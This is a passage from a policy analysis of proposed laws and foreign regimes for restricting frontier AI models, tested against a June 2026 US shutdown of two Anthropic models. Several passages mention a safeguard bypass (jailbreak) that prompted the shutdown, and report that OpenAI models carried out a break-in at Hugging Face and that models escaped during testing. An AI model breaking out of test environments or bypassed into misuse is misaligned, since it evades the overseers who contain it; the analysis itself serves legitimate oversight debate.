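A developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to strike down a final order as arbitrary, a challenge that export law doesn't allow. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the developer claimed that section 8 or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If Commerce withdrew a provisional order after 18 days, the length of the June ban, there would be no final order and probably no court review. A company that thought officials were punishing it for criticism might not get review either, because it would be challenging their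 motives rather than the law.

The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if the department had published methods for making one. The bill does not require the department to publish any, so a secretary could avoid assessments by leaving the methods unpublished. The emergency power would also be available as soon as the bill became law, while the outside organisations might not begin their assessments for about 18 months.

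The Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both Judiciary committees would get a copy of each order within three days, along with the reasons for it and any technical assessment. They would also get a report every six months. As in Lieu's bill, they would have no vote.

### The clause that binds the president

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't rely on another law for this unless that law expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to stop an order that broke this rule.

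The clause's main weakness is that it depends on the government's reason for acting. In June, Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military-intelligence services might get the models, which is not necessarily an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have replied that fear of a major cyberattack was a substantial part of the reason, which would have brought the order under section 8. But officials would have an incentive to play down the danger so that they could more easily use export law instead.

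The clause might also cover informal pressure. It applies to "any action that has the purpose or effect" of limiting or putting conditions on a model, which could include the White House's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI would still have to prove why officials had made the request, and be willing to sue them.

In August Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for new language on how developers contain their models, in response to the Hugging Face incident. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill already lets the secretary restrict a model inside its developer's own company, and the outside organisations would also have to consider internal use. But the bill has no detailed rules for test environments.

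### A permanent testing centre

Obernolte also sponsors a bill to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes the bill's aim as strengthening the government's approach to securing AI systems. At present an administration can reorganise the centre as it likes. The bill would make the centre harder to close but would not give it the power to block a model.

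The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The $100 million would be a third of what the Bureau of Industry and Security wants for export enforcement.

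### Mandatory tests before launch

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) nine months before the June order. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models, and developers would have to take part before they could release one. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that officials could demand a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

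The bill would replace voluntary testing with compulsory testing. It falls short of full licensing because a developer would apparently have to submit its model for testing but would not need to pass. The department could still delay a launch by testing slowly or asking for more material, and the developer would find it hard to tell whether the department was being cautious or obstructive.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

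Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most restrictive bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The bill would create a full licensing system, since the department would then have to approve advanced systems before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

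The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem because it includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would understand superintelligence to mean something well beyond human ability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong, since today's best models already match professionals at a wide range of work. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but few companies would want to rely on that with prison sentences at stake.

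Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the ban. They fear that superintelligence could escape human control. If it could, a rule about releases might come too late, so it makes sense to act during development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason.

### Which bills would limit the executive

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
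|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | None | Model above a computing threshold | Superintelligence, or other advanced AI |
| Decider | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | None; the centre only tests | Energy secretary | New AI department |
| Power to block | Any proportionate step, up to full shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | None | Until the developer takes part in testing | Permanent ban on superintelligence; approval needed for other advanced AI |
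| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not applicable | Until the developer complies | Ban permanent; pause lasts until rules exist |
| Court review | Appeals court in Washington | District court in Washington, for final orders | Not applicable | No special procedure | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Role of Congress | Report on each order, with no deadline | Copy of each order within three days; reports every six months | Sets the centre's budget | Must approve changes to which systems are covered | None in the sponsors' summary |
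| Existing executive powers | Unchanged | Barred for imminent catastrophic risk, otherwise unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Calls for export controls against superintelligence abroad |

Only the FRONTIER Act would take away a power the executive now claims over the release of American models. It would also give the commerce secretary clear authority to cut off Americans' access to models, which no existing law does. Whether the act would weaken the executive overall depends on how often officials could avoid section 8 by giving a different reason for a restriction.

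The AI Kill Switch Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Remote Access Security Act would only add to the executive's powers, the last by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use. The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead limit the executive's power to allow chip exports. The Sanders-Casar bill would give the government far more power over developers but would not let a president allow superintelligence.

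Neither of the July bills would require the administration to publish its framework for voluntary review or explain how it chooses trusted partners. Officials could continue to influence launches quietly under Lieu's bill. They could also do so under the FRONTIER Act, unless they were acting because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the five bills had become law by early December 2026. The testing centre bill has made the most progress, with approval from a committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees in July, and S. 2938 is still in the Senate Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. All five bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors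 will have to reintroduce them.

Trump can still veto what the new Democratic majorities pass, and overriding him would take the votes of about 29 House Republicans. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors and the AI Kill Switch Act has one. Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from AI executives such as Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, but Londono sees an appetite for heavy-handed regulation among members of the new Congress.

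The testing centre has the best chance of becoming law, since nobody on the committee opposed it and it gives officials no new power over companies. The Sanders-Casar bill has almost no chance while Trump is president. The AI Kill Switch Act would be fairly easy for a president to sign because it takes no power away from the presidency.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. The White House is likely to dislike the exclusive-means clause, judging by David Sacks's reaction to the AI OVERWATCH Act. But Trump has long wanted to override state AI laws, which this bill would partly do. Many Democrats dislike that part and will have less reason to accept it once they hold the majority. The two sides could agree to drop both clauses, which would preserve the state laws and let Trump keep using export law. The bill would then grant the emergency power without the clause that limits the president,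 giving the executive more power over AI models than it claimed in June.

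## How the European Union, Britain and China hold this power

The European Union already has a statute that lets officials take an AI model off the market, while Congress is still debating one. Britain has a respected testing institute, but it can't stop a release. In China, a company needs the government's approval to offer a chatbot to the public.

### The steps in the EU's AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024. National authorities enforce much of it, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Marcelin (2026) calls this arrangement hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it, the same threshold as in Anthropic's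 framework. A developer doesn't need approval to launch such a model, but it must tell the Commission that it is building one, then assess and reduce the risks.

If the AI Office has doubts about a model, it starts with technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". It can then demand documents. If those aren't enough, the Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, with at most three from any one country, according to the European Commission.

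American testers get whatever access a developer agrees to give them, whereas the European Commission can demand it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's procedural rules, allows it to ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let the company watch the tests.

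The most important power is in *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, as all requests must be. Judges would probably expect at least as much evidence for these harsher steps, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the drafters left this unclear.

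The grounds are also broad. When enforcement began, the Commission listed systemic risks that included hacking, weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Amodei's proposal leaves out the last two. A future Commission could call political answers it disliked manipulation, though it would have to defend that in court.

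A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which the FRONTIER Act's top penalty of $10 million a day would reach in 30 days. A developer that earned much more than the fine from its European customers might keep the model on sale and pay, although the Commission could probably fine it again for continuing.

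### Urgent bans, hearings and courts

Talks, documents and an evaluation could take months. For emergencies, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first find an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A dangerous ability alone is therefore not enough, but developers' duties to assess and reduce risks are so general that officials could usually allege a breach. The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim ban.

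The legal basis for these urgent bans looks weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act that require it to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither clause mentions interim bans. A developer could argue, much as Anthropic's customer Legion did in Washington, that the executive had given itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already allows it to seek a recall, and that a temporary ban is a less severe measure. No court has considered the question, since the regulation came into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

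Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted versions of the documents behind the findings, but its own staff can't. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that, for other measures, the Act borrows the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 law on product inspections. Under that law, officials must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

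The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel a fine or change the amount. The Commission would find it hard to argue that a "request" under Article 93 isn't a decision, because refusing one can bring a fine of 3% of turnover. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a ban, so a developer that wants its model back quickly has to ask the court for temporary relief, as it would in the United States.

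The European Parliament has no vote on individual restrictions. Its members can question the Commission, and after Anthropic announced Mythos, one of them asked whether the AI Office could enforce the rules on advanced models. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety. Parliament can also object that a regulation like July's exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission can keep it anyway. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission with two thirds of the votes cast, but it is very unlikely to do so over one model.

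### What Brussels has done since August

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July, left Article 93 unchanged. By early December the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to restrict or recall any model.

It has repeatedly asked companies for information, though. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, asked about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Anthropic had also had testing incidents, which affected three organisations. Both companies gave the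 Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how each company had changed its safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

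Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in the press doubt that the Commission has authority over incidents that happened in tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. The lawyers' argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased research prototype but weaker for any model then on sale in Europe, because its developer already had a duty to manage its risks.

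The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers partly define for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose those choices. An open letter in November, which two members of the European Parliament joined, asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims and to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market. Those powers will be of little use without that capacity, because a developer can easily contest a recall that rests on its own test results.

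### Britain's institute and the shutdown amendment

Britain's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's science and technology department. It has tested many of the leading models, some before release. No statute gives it powers over developers, so a company can refuse access or launch a model despite a bad result. Developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them, but the institute depends on their goodwill. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Two years later, backbenchers were trying to add emergency powers to a bill on another subject.

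*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. A company could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court, which can quash a minister's decision if it is unlawful.

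The government had not endorsed the amendment, and the House of Commons had not considered it, when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* appeared in the spring. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), which suggests the Commons had not added them to the bill. Neither version is known to have become law.

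Even if it had passed, the power would have been much weaker than the American one. Many of the models Britons use run on servers abroad, where a British minister can't order a shutdown. The minister could close a British data centre, but hospitals and banks might depend on other software running there. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", but the ITPro headline *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* points to the other difficulty, Britain's reliance on foreign technology.

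The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law, might apply. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm to people or to national security and ordinary laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Governments have been very reluctant to use the act and didn't do so even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it probably wouldn't be their first choice for a software flaw.

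### China's approval system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote them with six other agencies. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators have applied this to nearly every chatbot for the general public. Companies wait for approval before they launch, although the Chinese term for registration means something like "filing". The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

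A company first tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the regulator. Officials there run their own tests and pass the application to Beijing for a final decision. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were questioning models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, often about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. The process can take months.

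Article 4 of the measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard published in 2024 listed 31 risks, beginning with violations of those values, and told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. On a sample of these, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a second set, which contained at least 500 questions. A third set covered subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those questions, so it had to discuss China in terms that officials would accept rather than avoid the subject.

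China is the clearest existing case of a government making release depend on a model's political answers, and it sets out the requirement in published rules.

Chinese companies have little chance of overturning a refusal. They can ask the regulator to reconsider and then sue in an administrative court, but the regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and Chinese courts work under the party's leadership. In 2017 the president of China's highest court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. No AI developer is known to have won such a case, and a company that tried would still need the same officials to approve its next model.

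China's system controls dangerous abilities less completely. The 2024 tests measured which topics a model would discuss, not how well it could hack. The measures also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They were not written to stop a developer from publishing weights for people abroad to download, though officials can pressure a Chinese company in other ways.

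### What the United States could copy

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | The developer; a minister under the proposed powers | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| On what finding | A breach of the AI Act for an urgent ban; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | None now; an AI emergency under the proposal | A failed security assessment, including on political content |
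| Approval needed before launch | No | No | Yes, for most public services |
| Who can overturn it | Court of Justice | High Court, under the proposal | The regulator itself; courts that are not independent |
| Legislature's role | Wrote the law; can question officials | Would have to pass the power first | No vote on individual approvals |
| Used so far | Information requests only | Voluntary testing only | Routinely |

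Some of these differences reflect each government's place in the AI industry. The Commission mostly regulates American companies, so if it recalled a model, Europeans would lose a product but relatively few jobs, and the model would stay on sale elsewhere. An order from Washington can remove an American model worldwide, as the June order did, which is a good reason to require more evidence from Washington than from Brussels.

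Other differences are constitutional. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so it would probably win a vote on its own emergency order. Requiring such a vote would restrain an American president more, because the other party often controls at least one house of Congress. China's content rules for private users would violate the First Amendment if the United States adopted them, and restrictions based on Europe's broad grounds of manipulation and fundamental rights would also be hard to defend in American courts.

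Congress could adopt much of the European procedure without changing the American system of government. It could require officials to give exact reasons, let a developer's outside lawyers see the evidence, and guarantee a prompt hearing after an urgent ban. Outside lawyers in American trade cases already see confidential business records on similar terms, although a developer's lawyers would need security clearances to see classified evidence. Congress could also create an independent panel of experts who can warn officials about a model but cannot ban it. It would be wise to state more clearly than Article 93 does what officials must find before ordering a recall.

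Even China offers one useful example by publishing its pass marks. A Chinese developer can read what proportion of questions its model must answer or refuse, even if it doesn't know exactly what officials will ask. An American developer outside the White House's discussions can't read the framework for voluntary review.

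## Ways to limit the power by statute, tested on the June 2026 case

Several American groups have proposed laws that would let the government stop a dangerous model but would limit how officials use the power. The groups disagree mostly about how far to trust officials in the first days of an emergency and who should check them afterwards.

### Discretion and rules

People who favour wide executive discretion argue first that it lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department acted in June about a day after Amazon's warning reached the Treasury secretary, and a commission that had to schedule a vote would probably have taken longer. Alexander Hamilton made the general argument in 1788, crediting a single executive with "activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the phrase in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), along with Hamilton's point that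 the public knows whom to blame when one person is in charge.

Secrecy matters because evidence about a model may come from a spy or an intercepted call, and a president who has to publish it could lose the source. New threats also tend to appear before the laws that deal with them. Mark and Scher note that the Federal Aviation Administration was a response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. A law on releases passed in early June would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing.

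These are good reasons for letting officials act first and explain later, but they don't justify an order that lasts weeks without an explanation. Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials in Washington by 15 June, and the ban lasted another 15 days. As far as anyone outside knows, the main evidence came from a private company, not a spy. A judge can read even a spy's evidence in private. Hamilton's point about blame also applies poorly to a secret order. Commerce never published its letter, and a month later the head of its export bureau would not confirm who had raised the alarm.

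Statutory rules let companies plan ahead. Rasser argues that a developer can estimate the cost of a scheduled review, whereas the cost of a surprise shutdown has no clear upper limit. Rules also make unequal treatment easier to see. If a law had defined how serious a bypass must be to justify restricting a model, Anthropic could have asked Commerce to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An official who wanted to punish a critic would need the same kind of evidence as for any other company, and the Cato Institute thinks that requiring officials to publish their reasons encourages at least some objectivity.

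Rules can take years to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report. Officials can also apply a fair rule unfairly by investigating one company and leaving its rivals alone. If the rule is too narrow, they may use another law instead, as they did in June. It makes sense to give officials broad discretion for a few days, when nobody knows much, and far less once they have had time to test the model.

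### The main proposals

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national security think tank, wants Congress to build an independent review agency around CAISI, the government's testing centre. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would rely more on judges. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding safety standards, backed by an emergency power, for developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend $100 million a year on training. The Center for American Progress and Cato have set out principles for a law but not a full procedure.

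The two leading developers also have proposals, and both have an interest in how the law turns out. Anthropic (2026), the framework that accompanied Dario Amodei's essay, offers Congress several ways to block unsafe models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published in early June, would not let government testers block any model. The most detailed assessment is Khan (2026), a commentary with the same title written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

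### What would trigger an order

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new launches if the same standard applied to every developer. The company was defending its own product, but the warning is plausible because no developer is known to have built safeguards that nobody can bypass. A law therefore has to specify how much harm a bypass must make possible to justify a recall.

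Anthropic's framework has the narrowest trigger. An agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published its risk reports and outside evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

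One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. A judge could check the first three violations without knowing much about hacking. But a danger discovered between evaluations might not count as a violation.

ARI would let officials act against an imminent threat that its standards had failed to anticipate. Those standards would cover biological and other weapons, hacking, automated AI research, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the easiest category to abuse, since an official could call unwelcome political answers an influence operation. ARI says it has foreign governments' operations particularly in mind, but doesn't limit the category to them. Cato would limit the power to significant risks. It also thinks officials should have to identify a specific danger, rather than act because a model seems generally capable or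 took a lot of computing power to train.

The proposals also differ on how much evidence officials would need. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government and would let a restriction continue only with a written determination and an independently validated finding. ARI would have a court require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. Amazon's findings might have met that standard as proof that the bypass existed, but probably not as proof that severe harm was imminent.

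### Who would decide

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but it would have to publish the findings and its response, and it could be liable for severe harm afterwards. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

Khan writes that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and compares the arrangement to a government team of hackers with a disclosure rule attached. The blueprint avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but they are a poor answer to a biological attack, which a lawsuit can't undo. The deadline rule makes this worse, since models would get the least scrutiny when the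 testers were busiest. Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension instead.

OpenAI has since asked for more regulation. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane still pointed to the June blueprint as the way to achieve this, and did not propose giving the testers a veto.

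Rasser's agency could itself restrict a model. Every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, ending in written findings validated by a third party. Rasser argues that this would add little delay because it would run alongside developers' existing testing. But if the review held up each launch by five days and a company launched four models a year, its customers would wait 20 days in total, slightly longer than the June shutdown. Those delays would still be much less disruptive than the shutdown, because customers would be waiting for new models rather than losing one their businesses already relied on.

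Rasser's agency could also have Khan's deadline problem. He wants orders to lapse if officials miss their deadlines, which protects developers from endless delay but could let a dangerous model through if the agency is overloaded. CAISI has only about 30 staff.

ARI and Anthropic would both involve judges early. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials named in the statute could issue an emergency order after hearing from their technical advisers, but would have to petition a court within three days to keep it in force. One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to sue before imposing any remedy, except perhaps a provisional one against an imminent catastrophe. Both designs fit the rule in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case, that the government must go to court to stop speech. If judges decide that publishing a model is speech, a law like ARI's would be easier to defend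 than one that left the developer to sue.

### How much to restrict, and for how long

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the fix that ended the June standoff was a single filter tuned to block one technique. Officials had shut down two models over a problem that one filter could solve. Rasser would make the remedy depend on the danger:

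| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Narrower access and better records of use |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

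Officials would still have to decide which row applied, and in June Anthropic and the White House would have chosen different rows. But they would have been arguing about a defined question, and officials would have had to justify their choice in writing.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could seek fines or stop a developer from launching further models until it corrected a violation. The agency could restrict a model already on sale only in extreme cases. ARI would let officials order specific fixes as well as halt or recall a model.

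The time limits differ more. ARI's emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court. A petition would keep the order in force while the court considered it, but the order would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to check a reported danger, could then issue a temporary order, and would have to issue a full written determination within 30 days. Rasser argues that three days is enough, even for a frontier model, because the agency would only have to check one specific claim, using results it already had from the review before release. The Center for American Progress wants the power to be temporary but gives no number of days.

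### Reasons, appeals and votes

Rasser would require the agency to publish unclassified findings even when it also wrote a secret assessment. Cato wants public reasons that scientists and the industry could criticise. Either rule would have helped in June, when customers learned from Bloomberg what the letter contained.

None of this would reveal who gets early access to a model, and officials can influence that access without restricting anything. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the title of "trusted partner" has no established criteria. It wants NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A power company could then show that it qualified, and a political party's campaign would find it harder to get early access through friends in the White House.

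Rasser, ARI, Anthropic, Cato and the Center for American Progress all want some right of appeal. Anthropic asks for expedited review and a rule that models of equal ability must meet the same standard, which would let a developer cite a rival's treatment as evidence. Congress should probably also give customers a right to sue, because a developer that depends on officials' goodwill may prefer to negotiate. In June the only company that went to court was a customer, Legion LegalTech.

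Of these groups, only the Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might override an individual order. A president could veto an ordinary override, so a rule that long orders lapse unless Congress approves them would be a stronger check. Neither kind of vote would matter in an order's first few weeks. ARI and Rasser give Congress a slower role by having the whole system expire, after nine years in ARI's case, unless Congress renews it following a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

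### June 2026, day by day

We test each design as if it had been law when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The government and outside testers had already examined Fable 5 and missed Amazon's technique, so we assume that a compulsory review would have missed it too. We count time from 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, when the real letter arrived, and assume that Anthropic's fix is ready on 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls.

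Under Rasser's design, Amazon's report starts a 72-hour review, and both models stay online over the weekend. The agency's testers try the technique on Fable 5 and then on other models. If Anthropic's later results were right, the testers find that GPT-5.5 can spot the same flaws and that even the small Haiku 4.5 can produce the same exploit. By Monday evening the agency classifies the bypass as narrow and orders a patch and monitoring. Anthropic builds its filter while its foreign researchers keep working, and nobody loses access. The agency publishes its full determination by 15 July.

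But the agency might have agreed with David Sacks, who described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. It would then have put Fable 5 under temporary restrictions on Monday and kept them until the fix was ready on 30 June. The public would have lost the model for 15 days, only three fewer than it actually did. Vetted defenders could have kept Mythos 5 throughout, which would have been a large improvement. For ordinary users, though, the outcome depends much more on the agency's technical judgement than on the procedure.

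Under ARI's design, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have sent much the same order on Friday evening, if the statute had named his office, and Anthropic would have shut both models down. The government would then have had until Monday evening to petition a court. If its lawyers had decided that verbal evidence of a few known flaws wasn't enough, the shutdown would have ended after three days. If they had petitioned, the order would have continued while the judge considered it. ARI doesn't specify how long that may last, so Congress would need to choose a limit carefully. A seven-day limit would have allowed a shutdown of up to ten days, and a 15-day limit would have allowed up to 18, as long as the real one.

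Another rule in ARI's blueprint could have hurt Anthropic more than the emergency power. When a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, as Anthropic and the government did in June, the default is to halt deployment until they resolve the dispute. Unless Congress applied the 72-hour limit to these halts too, officials could use them to avoid the court.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have had no obvious grounds to act. The required reports and evaluations presumably existed, and Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator because it was an investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's blueprint would have left the decision to Anthropic, which thought the finding was minor.

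| Design | Friday 12 June | Monday 15 June | Days Fable 5 is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real order | Both models go offline | Anthropic meets officials | 18 |
| Rasser, bypass judged narrow | Review begins; models stay online | Agency orders a patch | 0 |
| Rasser, bypass judged serious | Review begins; models stay online | Agency restricts Fable 5 | 15 |
| ARI, government doesn't go to court | Both models go offline | Order lapses | 3 |
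| ARI, government goes to court | Both models go offline | Government files its petition | Up to 3 plus the court's time limit |
| Anthropic | Agency has no listed violation | No change | 0 |
| OpenAI | Testers can't block the model | No change | 0 |

A short shutdown is only better if the danger was small. If Amazon's technique had instead given every user the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, ARI's order would have stopped that on Friday evening. Rasser's agency would have spent the weekend confirming the danger while attackers used the model, and under Anthropic's framework the agency might have waited weeks for a new evaluation. ARI's design therefore works best across both scenarios, if the court rules quickly. Adding Rasser's graded remedies would improve it, because Lutnick could then have restricted Fable 5 without also restricting Mythos 5.

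### The same test with an open-weight model

If an American developer published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 and Amazon found the same weakness three days later, none of the designs would do much good, because users could keep the copies they had. Khan notes that the developer couldn't even report incidents reliably, because it wouldn't see how people were using the model.

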